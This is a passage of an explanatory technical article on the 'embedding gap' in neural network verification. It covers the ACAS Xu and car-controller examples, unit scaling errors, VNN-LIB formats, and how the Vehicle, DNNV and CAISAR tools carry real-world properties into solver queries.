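# The embedding gap: real-world properties and the input regions that stand for them in neural network verification

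## What a requirement says and what a verifier checks

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. People who want such proofs usually start from a requirement about the world. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, comes with several requirements written by its engineers. One of them forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving closer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how the file that a verifier reads expresses this requirement as intervals on five numbers and a constraint on the output, with no mention of aircraft.

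The embedding gap is the mismatch between what a property is meant to cover and the set of vectors over which a verifier proves it. When the two differ, a correct proof may not establish the original requirement. The gap is small for ACAS Xu, where it is mostly a matter of units and scaling. It is much larger for a chatbot that has to recognise every way of asking whether it is human, because nobody can write down the set of such questions, let alone the set of vectors that stand for them.

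### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A verifier treats a network as a function f from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ, which takes a vector of m numbers and returns a vector of n numbers. The network alternates weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. It has ten outputs, one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

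*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's format, which most verifiers now share. A tool receives a network f, a property and a time limit. The property consists of an input region S and a set T of acceptable outputs, and it is true if f(x) lies in T for every x in S. The tool may prove the property or find a counterexample, an x in S with f(x) outside T, which anyone can check by running the network. It may also give up, because time ran out or because its method was too coarse.

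VNN-LIB, the standard text format for these queries, expresses a property through its negation. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds when the tool shows that no vector fits the description. Papers differ in what they mean by the answer "true". *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it to mean that the network satisfies its specification. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use it to mean that some input matches the query, so the property fails if the query describes a violation.

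S contains infinitely many vectors, so no tool can try them one by one. One family of methods relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear on either side of zero. Once the side is fixed for every neuron, linear programming can solve the remaining problem exactly, but an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of sides. Another family carries upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. This is fast, but the bounds grow loose, and a loose bound that crosses the limit does not show that the property is false. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines the two approaches. It computes bounds, splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose, and computes bounds again for each case. A property that adds its own cases therefore takes longer to verify.

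The usual property is local robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to every vector near a chosen vector x̂, such as a photograph of a cat that it classifies correctly. "Near" usually means that no coordinate differs from that of x̂ by more than a small number ε, so |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, also written ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε. This region, called the ε-box around x̂, is a square with sides of length 2ε when there are two coordinates and a hypercube with sides of the same length when there are 3,072. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is a single step among the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file.

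Cordeiro and colleagues class local robustness as a geometric property, defined without reference to what the data mean. That is much of what makes it convenient, since a script can generate a thousand such properties from a dataset without anyone having to define a cat. Its weakness is that the script doesn't check whether the box contains the cat pictures that matter.

### Three lemmas between the system and the network

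In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) described the problem with a model that Cordeiro and colleagues later repeated. A program s, written in ordinary code, needs a function that nobody knows how to write by hand, such as one from sensor readings to steering. The function's inputs, such as readings in metres, scenes or sentences, belong to a problem space. Engineers train a network f to stand in for the missing function. An embedding function e turns a problem-space object into an input vector for f, and an unembedding function u turns the output vector back into a meaningful result. The program then uses u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u. Examples of embedding functions include scaling a measurement to the range from 0 to 1, resizing an image, and a sentence encoder, which is itself a large neural network.

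The model has a property at each level. The program property Ψ concerns the whole system. The solution property Φ concerns the wrapped network, in problem-space terms. The network property Ξ concerns f alone and speaks only of vectors. A proof of Ψ then splits into three lemmas:

1. Ξ(f): the network has the network property.
2. For every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
3. For every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).

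When g is f and h is u ∘ f ∘ e, the three statements together imply Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), the requirement on the finished system.

The example in *Vehicle* is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a gusting crosswind. At each time step, the controller receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position, x and y, and returns a change c(x, y) in its sideways velocity. Ψ is the statement that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor error is at most 0.25. Φ is the statement that |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre line.

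For this car, the third lemma takes only short algebra. The controller's output can be written as −2x + y + d, where Φ gives |d| < 1.25. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old positions and velocities, so the car's next position equals d, plus the shift in the wind, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error. In the worst case, these terms add up to just under 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, the edge of the road. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so Φ applies again, and the same argument holds at every later step. The function e scales readings from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1, u leaves its input unchanged, and Ξ is the inequality of Φ rewritten for the scaled values.

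*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way for a network that chooses antibiotic doses. A solver checks that no single dose can raise the drug's peak concentration above the safe limit, and a separate proof extends this to any number of doses.

Specialised solvers suit the first lemma, and interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks each step, suit the third. Interactive provers do not suit the first because, according to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network that anyone had verified wholly inside one had a few hundred neurons, against millions for the solvers. Neither kind of tool suits the middle lemma. The solvers cannot reason about arbitrary code inside e and u. An interactive prover could in principle, but a person would first have to write out Ξ, a statement about uninterpretable numbers that grows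 with the size of the input, potentially to hundreds of thousands of variables. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, a set of seminar slides by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), shows a type of prover beside each outer step and three question marks beside the embedding step.

So the gap lies in the implication from Ξ to Φ. A VNN-LIB file has no place for e, u or Φ, and anyone who writes Ξ by hand assumes the middle lemma, usually without stating it.

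### The middle lemma as a statement about sets

Let M be the set of things that the requirement covers, and suppose that Φ demands a result from some acceptable set G for each of them. Ξ demands an output in T for each vector in S. Write e(M) for the vectors that e produces from the members of M. The middle lemma then follows from two inclusions:

e(M) ⊆ S  and  u(T) ⊆ G.

To prove this, note that if p is in M, then e(p) is in S, so g(e(p)) is in T, so u(g(e(p))) is in G. (For the car, the acceptable output depends on the readings, and the same argument applies pair by pair.) The second inclusion is rarely a problem. For a classifier, T might be the set of outputs in which *cat* has the highest score, and u returns the name of the highest-scoring class.

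The first inclusion is the difficult part, and the middle lemma needs it because the lemma must hold for every g. If even one p in M has its vector e(p) outside S, some g can behave perfectly on S and badly at e(p), which makes Ξ(g) true and Φ false.

This argument still holds if S is larger than e(M). S is nearly always larger because verifiers work with simple shapes such as boxes, and e(M) seldom has a simple shape. The extra points in S cause problems of their own, though, which differ from those caused by leaving out part of e(M).

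### Cases outside the region

Suppose the car's property leaves out the sensor error and covers readings only up to 3 metres, where the road ends. The verifier correctly proves this smaller property. But a car at 2.9 metres with a sensor error of 0.25 produces a reading of 3.15, which the proof doesn't cover, so the network may or may not behave well there. Shrinking S can only make a proof easier, so the mistake looks like a successful verification, and nothing in the verifier's answer reveals the omission.

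Such omissions are normal for images and sentences. Nobody has a precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, people approximate them with a union of small regions around the training examples. The property stays unproved for inputs between the regions. Casadio and colleagues study the requirement that a chatbot disclose what it is. "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" both belong to the M of that requirement, but a box around the vector of one need not contain the vector of the other.

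### Vectors that stand for nothing

Cordeiro and colleagues give a minimal example of the opposite problem, where the region includes inputs that mean nothing. An input has two possible values, yes and no, which e codes as 0.0 and 1.0, so e(M) consists of two points. A query can describe it exactly as x = 0 or x = 1, but each "or" splits the problem into cases. Twenty such inputs allow 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and types with more than two values allow even more. The common solution is to write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. This single constraint avoids the split, but it admits meaningless values such as 0.005 and 0.97.

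When the input region includes points that cannot occur, a proof over it is still valid, but it is harder to get and sometimes impossible. Suppose a network with one yes/no input, encoded as 0 or 1, computes f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.25, which takes only two ReLU neurons, and the requirement is that f(x) ≥ 0. The requirement holds at both inputs that can occur, where the value is 0.25. It fails over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a verifier can correctly return x = 0.5, where the value is −0.25. The engineer then has a true requirement, no proof of it, and a counterexample that no user can ever enter. This is obvious with a single input, but nobody can tell by looking at a long vector of the sort a sentence encoder produces whether it corresponds to a real input.

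One remedy keeps the interval and adds a test. Ladner and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose inputs represent the true/false variables of a logical formula but range over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Part of the network computes a second output, which is positive whenever some input is neither 0 nor 1. The query accepts a counterexample only if that output is zero or less, which rules out vectors that don't represent a true/false assignment. The test doesn't remove the need to consider separate cases, though, because it is made of ReLU neurons that the verifier may have to split on.

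A region can consist almost entirely of inputs that stand for no real case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a study of how hard verification becomes in principle, encodes the tape of a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) as a number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. For example, 1/3 encodes a tape because it is 0.111… in base 4, while 1/8 does not because it is 0.02. The verification problem covers the whole interval, but a number drawn at random from it has zero probability of encoding a tape. The construction is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the volume of a verified region does not indicate how many real cases the region contains.

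### Objects with a different right answer

A region may also contain vectors of meaningful inputs that the requirement was not meant to cover. Casadio and colleagues report that the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing no longer asks whether the chatbot is human, but if its vector lies in S, Ξ requires the network to treat it as a question about identity.

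If the network handles the stray sentence correctly, Ξ is false and the verifier cannot prove it. If the verifier does prove Ξ, the network is guaranteed to get that sentence wrong. A stronger verifier does not fix this. Neither does the common practice of training a network to be robust on the regions where it will later be verified, because that teaches it the wrong answer for the stray sentence.

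The middle lemma does not prevent this. The inclusion e(M) ⊆ S still holds and Φ is still true for every member of M, but the problem lies with objects outside M, which Φ does not cover. Preventing it requires that S also contain no vector in e(M′), where M′ is the set of things with a different right answer. Whether this is possible depends on e. If e maps the two sentences to different vectors, a smaller or better-shaped S may separate them. If e maps both to the same vector, no choice of S can separate them, and neither can any network, because f receives the same input for both.

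Changing the size of S reduces one error but increases another. A larger region covers more of M, but it also includes more meaningless vectors and more embeddings of inputs that the requirement doesn't cover. In experiments on sentences, Casadio and colleagues found that smaller boxes were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences of the right kind. Changing the shape of S is more promising, but it requires some knowledge of where e maps inputs.

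### Where the term comes from

In the January 2024 draft of *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of any practical way to prove the middle lemma and so connect a solver's result to a larger proof. Casadio and colleagues, writing about sentences the same year, use it for the mismatch itself, in two senses. The mathematical sense is that e has no full inverse, because sentences form a discrete set and most vectors in the space don't come from any sentence. The looser sense covers any distortion that e introduces, such as placing unlike sentences close together.

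The two senses explain different failures. The missing inverse explains the meaningless vectors and the counterexamples that nobody can translate back. An e that places unlike things together explains proofs of wrong answers. Poor coverage is harder to assign to one sense. Casadio and colleagues trace it to the missing inverse, arguing that a region with almost no sentences in it covers almost none of the ones that matter. But an e that scatters sentences of similar meaning far apart would also cause poor coverage, and so would a simple mistake like the car's missing 0.25.

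In 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues presented the gap to programming-language researchers as one of five open problems in neural network verification, and named *Vehicle* as the only attempt at language support for it. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, use the term more narrowly, for the step from the variables a user writes to the network's variables. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write of a "symbolic/sub-symbolic gap" and combine the three lemmas into two: a property of the network, and a proof that any function with this property keeps the system safe. The controller in their version of the car example takes unscaled sensor readings, so no e appears. If a system has a scaling step or an encoder,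 one of the two parts must still account for it. Φ denotes the system's safety property in the 2026 paper, but the condition on the inputs in *Mining Verdict Boundaries*.

These readings suit different kinds of e. When e is a formula that a program can invert, as with metres and scaled numbers, closing the gap is a translation problem that a compiler can solve. A sentence encoder has no such formula, and often there is no exact description of M to translate. Daggitt and colleagues describe their own tool as not easily applicable to language and vision, which lack clear criteria of correctness.

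## Physical quantities: writing the unit conversion into the specification

When a network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, the embedding function e usually subtracts one constant from each input and divides by another. Raw quantities differ too much in size for the network to train well. In ACAS Xu, the distance to the intruder can reach 60,760 feet, while its direction is an angle between −π and π. The manual for CAISAR, a specification tool from the French research institute CEA-List, gives unstable training as the reason for scaling such inputs.

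An e of this kind has an exact inverse, so proving the middle lemma takes only school algebra. A person or a program still has to do the algebra, and a query with a mistake in it runs just as a correct one does.

### The car controller by hand

Write x for the car's current sensor reading in metres, x′ for the previous one and y for the network's output. (The formula in the previous section used y for the earlier reading; the letters here match those in solver queries.) Φ requires

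−1.25 < y + 2x − x′ < 1.25

whenever x and x′ both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The network receives the scaled readings x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (x′ + 4)/8. The lower limit of −3.25 becomes 0.75/8 = 0.09375, and the upper limit of 3.25 becomes 7.25/8 = 0.90625. The input region S is therefore the square in which x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

The output constraint takes more work, because it mentions the readings as well as the output. Inverting the scaling gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and x′ = 8x₁ − 4, so

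y + 2x − x′ = y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

Φ keeps this quantity between −1.25 and 1.25. Adding 4 throughout gives the constraint in the network's own terms:

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

The constraint can fail on either side, so the property becomes two queries. Both contain the four bounds on x₀ and x₁. One adds the inequality y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75, and the other adds y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25. The network satisfies Φ exactly when neither query has a solution. Daggitt and colleagues print the two queries that the *Vehicle* compiler generates for the car, and their numbers match the ones here.

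For this e, every permitted pair of readings has its vector in S, and every vector in S comes from exactly one permitted pair. A proof of Ξ therefore also proves Φ, and any counterexample can be converted back into metres. However, the queries are harder to understand than the original property. The original limit of 1.25 does not appear in them, and few people who saw 2.75 and 5.25 in a file would think of a road six metres wide.

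### An aircraft property in feet

Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers an intruder directly ahead and moving closer. DNNV is a Python framework that passes one specification to several verifiers. Its documentation page *Examples* gives the property's limits in physical units and the constants for scaling them. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the same constants for the networks in the competition's benchmark repository. The last column below shows the limits after scaling.

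| Input | Limits in property 3 | Subtract | Divide by | Limits on the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading of intruder (radians) | 3.10 to 3.141593 | 0 | 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5000 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
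| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The table's four decimal places are too few for a real query. A verifier given −0.3035 to −0.2986 would cover distances from about 1,501.9 to 1,797.2 feet and miss nearly five feet of the required range. Any rounding of the bounds has to be outwards so that the query covers the whole range.

The networks' outputs have their own scaling. The original score is about 373.95 times the output, plus about 7.52. Property 3 can be checked without this conversion because it only forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, which would make it the advice ACAS Xu recommends. All five scores are scaled the same way, so their order doesn't change.

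Property 1 is different because it contains a threshold for an output score. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) states the property in physical units. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500. On the network's scale, the threshold of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.519)/373.950, or about 3.991.

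The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet becomes exactly 0.6 after scaling, and the two speeds become −0.45 and 0.45. The version in physical units is easier to read, but these values suggest that someone chose the limits on the network's scale and converted them afterwards.

### Wrong scalings that still run

A solver works on plain numbers, so it can't check units. Suppose an engineer forgets the car's scaling and copies the metres into the query, so that x₀ and x₁ range from −3.25 to 3.25 and the limit is |y + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25. The query is still well formed, but its region now stands for readings from −30 to 22 metres, and every good controller fails it. When the current reading is 3.25 and the previous one is −3.25, Φ requires y to lie between −11 and −8.5. For the same input vector, the miscopied query requires y to lie between about −2.97 and −0.47. The verifier returns a counterexample,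 and the engineer may spend a week retraining a good controller. If the retraining succeeds, the new controller corrects far too weakly.

Scaling twice can fail in the other direction. If one script scales the bounds and a second scales them again, 0.09375 becomes about 0.512 and 0.90625 becomes about 0.613. On the network's scale, these stand for readings from 0.09 to 0.91 metres, a strip about 80 centimetres wide on one side of the centre line. If the output limits are right, any network that satisfies the correct property also satisfies this one. The verifier then reports a proof that covers one sixty-fourth of the pairs of readings it should.

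Both mistakes could realistically happen with ACAS Xu. According to MathWorks, two versions of the 45 networks are in use, with the same architecture. One version takes feet, radians and feet per second directly, and the other needs scaled inputs. Every network has five inputs and five outputs, so a query written for one version loads on the other without an error.

- With scaled bounds and the network that takes feet, property 3 concerns an intruder about minus 0.3 feet away from an aircraft flying at less than a foot per second.
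- With bounds in feet and the network that needs scaled inputs, the intruder is more than 17,000 miles away and the aircraft is flying at over a million feet per second.

Output scaling is even easier to overlook. If the engineer scales the inputs of property 1 correctly but leaves the threshold at 1,500, the query allows original scores of up to about 560,000. The property is then likely to be proved, but the proof is almost useless. Converting the finished query back into physical units would expose any of these errors in a minute, but the usual workflow doesn't prompt anyone to do this.

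### What a VNN-LIB file can express

In VNN-LIB 1.0, the names of the network's inputs begin with X and those of its outputs with Y, and the user can compare these variables with numbers. The format has no named functions, so the user can't define the conversion (x + 4)/8 once and refer to it, and the file contains only the converted values.

VNN-LIB 1.0 also requires users to flatten tensors into one long list. A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed shape, such as an image with rows, columns and colours. The format cannot refer to a dataset, so a property of two hundred images needs two hundred sets of numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that the format assumes one network with one input and one output, has no types to distinguish floating-point numbers from exact ones, and has no formal grammar. Without a grammar, solvers adopted incompatible variants.

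It is even unclear how much arithmetic version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues describe version 2.0 as keeping the same arithmetic, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 could not express. This matters for a property like the car's, which mixes inputs and outputs in one inequality. Designers of one competition benchmark had that problem with a controller for taxiing aircraft, whose output had to stay close to a linear function of its input. They added a connection to the network that copies the inputs to the output layer, and then another layer to compute the linear function. Designers of a benchmark on power grids moved sines and cosines into the network for a similar reason.

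Roy and colleagues object to such editing when it merges several networks into one to fit the format. The verifier then checks the merged file instead of the separate files that run in deployment, and a solver can't reuse results about one copy of a network for another copy.

Version 2.0 came out on 14 December 2025. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a formal grammar and semantics, a standard command line for calling verifiers, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. A query now starts with a version number and declares its networks before it makes any assertions about them. Leaving out the version number, one of the car's two queries could look like this:

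```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

The numbers in square brackets after the type give the shape, and X[0] is the first entry. The type "real" allows a solver to reason about exact real numbers, as many solvers do, even though networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. A user who chooses this type accepts that the answer may be wrong because of rounding. The user can instead name a floating-point type such as float32.

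A query can also declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can constrain values inside a network. If two declarations refer to the same network, the user can declare them equal, which lets a solver share work between them. This helps with properties that compare a network's outputs for two different inputs, such as a requirement that the output never falls when an input rises.

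None of this gives e a name. The grammar in Roy and colleagues' paper has no user-defined functions, no datasets and no variables apart from those of the declared networks. A determined user could write out the inverse scaling wherever a reading occurs, replacing the first upper bound with

```
(assert (<= (+ (* 8.0 X[0]) -4.0) 3.25))
```

which at least has 3.25 metres in it. But every further mention of a reading would need its own 8 and its own 4. The user could also save e as a tiny network, declare it alongside the controller, and require its outputs to equal the controller's inputs. The conversion would then sit in a model file, where a person reading the query couldn't see it. Roy and colleagues intend VNN-LIB as a common target for higher-level tools, and readable conversions fit more naturally in those tools.

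Adoption in 2026 was quick but incomplete. In that year's competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't recognise. The organisers aim to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

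### The car property in Vehicle, line by line

*Vehicle* is a specification language as well as the paper that introduced it. Its purpose, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023), in *The Vehicle Tutorial*, put it, includes writing a property over the problem space instead of the network's input space. The specification of the car in the later paper takes about twenty lines. It starts with the type of the controller's input:

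```
type Input = Tensor Rat [2]
```

This is a tensor of two rational numbers. The next lines give names to the two positions in it:

```
currentSensor = 0
previousSensor = 1
```

The published listing calls position 0 `currentPosition` in this line and `currentSensor` everywhere else, which would leave `currentSensor` undefined. The right name is `currentSensor`, which the specification's translation into Agda, an interactive theorem prover, uses throughout. The two names also mean different things in this problem, because the sensor's reading of the position has some error.

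After a similar pair of lines for the output, a tensor with a single entry called `velocity`, comes the network:

```
@network
controller : Input -> Output
```

This declares that a function called `controller` exists and gives its type. There is no file name and no description of layers, because the user supplies the trained network later, when compiling the specification. The embedding function follows:

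```
normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = forall i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0
```

The expression `x ! i` means entry i of x, and `forall i` here builds a new tensor by applying the formula to each entry. This definition is the embedding function e, written once in a form that anyone can check against the car's software. The unembedding function u does nothing in this example, so the specification has no separate line for it.

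Two definitions then state the requirement in metres. `safeInput x` is true when both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. `safeOutput x` first computes the controller's answer,

```
let y = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
```

and then requires y plus twice the current reading minus the previous one to lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The listing contains a second slip at this point. It gives `safeOutput` the type `Output -> Bool`, but x is the pair of readings, so the type should be `Input -> Bool`, as it is in the Agda translation.

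The last lines state the property itself:

```
@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

Here `forall` has its usual logical meaning: for every pair of readings x, if x is a safe input, then the output is safe. Since x is in metres, this is Φ, not Ξ. The compiler works out the scaled queries by eliminating the variables in metres, and the user doesn't normally see 2.75 or 5.25.

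The car's specification needs only two of *Vehicle*'s four special kinds of declaration. The other two are `@parameter`, for a number that the user supplies at compile time, and `@dataset`, for a collection of data too large to write out. In an example from the Vehicle manual page *Verifying a specification*, the command that compiles a robustness property for images of handwritten digits specifies the network file, the files of training images and labels, and a value of 0.1 for the parameter `epsilon`.

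The car's specification would also benefit from a parameter for the sensor's error, because both numbers in Φ depend on it. If the error is at most s metres, the readings to cover extend to 3 + s, and the algebra in the previous section leaves a margin of 2 − 3s for the controller. With s = 0.25, these are 3.25 and 1.25. For a sensor accurate to 0.1 metres, they would be 3.1 and 1.7, and changing s would update both. In the hand-written queries, every number on the right-hand side would have to change, and nothing would show how they were connected.

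According to Daggitt and colleagues, *Vehicle*'s type checker tracks the shape of every tensor, so it rejects a reference to a third sensor reading or a network with the wrong number of inputs. It doesn't track units. In the listing, `normalise` takes an `Input` and returns an `Input`, so readings in metres and scaled readings have the same type. A user who forgot to normalise (`controller x`) or normalised twice (`controller (normalise (normalise x))`) would get no type error.

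For the car, either mistake would be noticeable because a good controller would fail verification. The output constraint also uses the readings x, and a wrong scaling inside the controller's argument means that the controller's input no longer matches them. In property 3 of ACAS Xu, the output constraint doesn't mention the inputs, so a doubled scaling could pass unnoticed. Writing e into the specification makes such an error visible, but someone still has to read the specification to find it.

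Using one specification for everything carries a further risk, because *Vehicle* can also turn a property into a training objective. A developer who omits `normalise` from the specification would then train the network to satisfy the wrong property and verify that it does. The proof would hold for a car whose software also fed raw metres to the network, but not for the car with the scaling step.

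### Where DNNV and CAISAR put the conversion

DNNV's documentation handles property 3 by converting the limits. The user writes the minimum and maximum of each input in physical units, along with the means and ranges, and two lines of Python compute the scaled minimum and maximum. The property then covers every x between those scaled limits. Readers can see the constants, which is an improvement on a file of unexplained decimals, but x is still a scaled vector.

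For ACAS Xu this makes no difference to the region. Each input is scaled separately and in a way that preserves order, so converting the two ends of an interval converts everything between them. If a conversion reversed the order, say by turning a distance into a measure of closeness, the converted minimum would exceed the converted maximum, so the region would be empty and the property would be true of every network. Converting the ends is also not enough for the car, because its output constraint includes the readings. The user would have to do the algebra for that constraint by hand.

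An earlier edition of the CAISAR manual gave ACAS Xu properties directly in scaled numbers, with a warning that they would not match the stated requirement. A later edit to the same page added a promise of built-in functions for normalisation. CAISAR's example file for ACAS Xu now defines the conversions itself in WhyML, the language of the Why3 program verifier, on which CAISAR builds. The file names conditions such as "directly ahead" and "moving towards" and expresses them in feet and radians.

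The file contains each of the ten properties in two forms. In the first, the variable is a scaled vector, and the function `denormalize_input` converts it to physical units before the conditions apply. In the second, the variable is in physical units, and a short program scales it, runs the network and, where the property has a threshold, converts the score back. The second form resembles the *Vehicle* specification of the car and follows the same order as the aircraft's software.

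CAISAR translates the program by editing the network. VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express the scaling, but network files can contain additions, multiplications and divisions, so CAISAR adds the scaling to the front of the network and the inverse scaling to the end. The new network takes feet and returns scores on their original scale, so an ordinary verifier can check it against limits in feet.

Alberti and colleagues ran four verifiers on all ten properties, each on one network, to measure the overhead this adds. Marabou and maraboupy are the same solver, but maraboupy has a Python wrapper around it.

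| Verifier | Answers with scaled inputs | Answers with physical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10, all the same as before; 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, both the same as before; the rest ran out of time |
| maraboupy | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10, all of them counterexamples that other verifiers' proofs contradict |
| Marabou | 7 of 10 | none, because it lacks an operation that the edited network needs |

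In exact arithmetic the two forms are equivalent, so every change in the table comes from the tools. The most troubling results are from maraboupy, which proved the scaled form of properties 4, 5 and 9 and then reported counterexamples to the physical form. On property 10, its result contradicted those of the other three verifiers even with scaled inputs. Alberti and colleagues think rounding may explain the contradiction, since CAISAR writes numbers in double precision and the ACAS Xu networks use single precision. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. False counterexamples are the less dangerous kind of error, because running the original network on the reported input exposes them.

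The slowdown occurs because CAISAR splits the input vector into separate numbers, scales each one and rejoins them, whereas verifiers work best on whole tensors. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the software package for repeating these experiments, includes small patches to Marabou and nnenum. As acknowledged in its documentation, this is in tension with the claim that CAISAR uses verifiers unmodified. The patches affect only how the tools read their input.

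The package's instructions also show that the "scaled" results come from the form of each property that uses `denormalize_input`. That form also states its conditions in feet and converts them just as explicitly. So the worse results in the table seem to come from putting the conversion inside the network rather than from writing it into the specification. CAISAR's developers consider it an open question how much of a specification belongs in the network.

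Work on the tool continues. Version 5.0, dated 19 December 2025, supports robustness properties over a whole input domain (OCaml, *package caisar*, 2025). The package index has since added version 6.0.

### Whether these tools close the gap

In the 2025 version of *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues wrote that DNNV and CAISAR focus on making verifiers interchangeable, and that neither solves the embedding gap or supports training. That same year, Alberti and colleagues presented CAISAR as bridging the gap between what a user specifies and what a verifier checks. They cite the *Vehicle* group for the term "embedding gap" and use property 1 of ACAS Xu as their example.

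Both statements can be defended, because the two groups expect different things. If closing the gap means that a person can write Φ in feet, state e once, and have a program produce what the verifier needs, then CAISAR closes it for ACAS Xu. The experiments show that the method is slow and that one of the solvers it uses is unreliable, but CAISAR does perform the translation. By that standard, the claim by Daggitt and colleagues is out of date for CAISAR. It holds better for DNNV, at least as documented, because the user has to convert the limits and DNNV returns counterexamples in scaled units.

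Daggitt and colleagues also want to use the result in a proof about the whole system, such as the proof that the car never leaves the road, so *Vehicle* exports the verified property to Agda. Alberti and colleagues give no comparable example, but their starting point is promising because Why3 is designed to verify ordinary programs and can already pass goals to interactive provers. The CAISAR paper contains no response to the criticism about training.

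CAISAR has the advantage of supporting more verifiers. Alberti and colleagues count nine, while the *Vehicle* paper describes queries only for Marabou. Roy and colleagues object to merged networks because the verified file is not the deployed file. The same objection applies to CAISAR's edited networks, but with less force. The deployed system applies the scaling and then the network, so a network with the scaling built in is arguably closer to what runs on the aircraft than the bare network is.

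Neither language can check that the specification and the deployed software use the same e. CAISAR's example file subtracts 19,791.0 from the distance to the intruder, while DNNV and MathWorks subtract 19,791.091. With CAISAR's constant, the distance limit in property 1 becomes about 0.6000015 on the network's scale instead of 0.6. If the aircraft's software uses the longer constant, a proof in CAISAR doesn't cover a strip of distances about an inch wide. An inch is harmless at ten miles, but a larger discrepancy would produce no warning either.

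## How a compiler turns a property in real units into solver queries

The *Vehicle* property for the car covers every pair of sensor readings in metres, but a solver query can use only the network's variables. In VNN-LIB 2.0, as Roy and colleagues define it, a query also contains no "for all" or "there exists". A compiler therefore has to remove the user's variables and work out what the property implies for the network's inputs and outputs.

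The compiler also changes the form of the network. In the specification, `controller` is a function that the user can apply to any expression of the right type, including the output of another network. In a query, a network is a relation between input and output variables. The 2025 slides by Daggitt and colleagues list both changes among the compiler's tasks, along with the practical task of keeping compile time from growing faster than the number of inputs and outputs.

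### Solving for the user's variables

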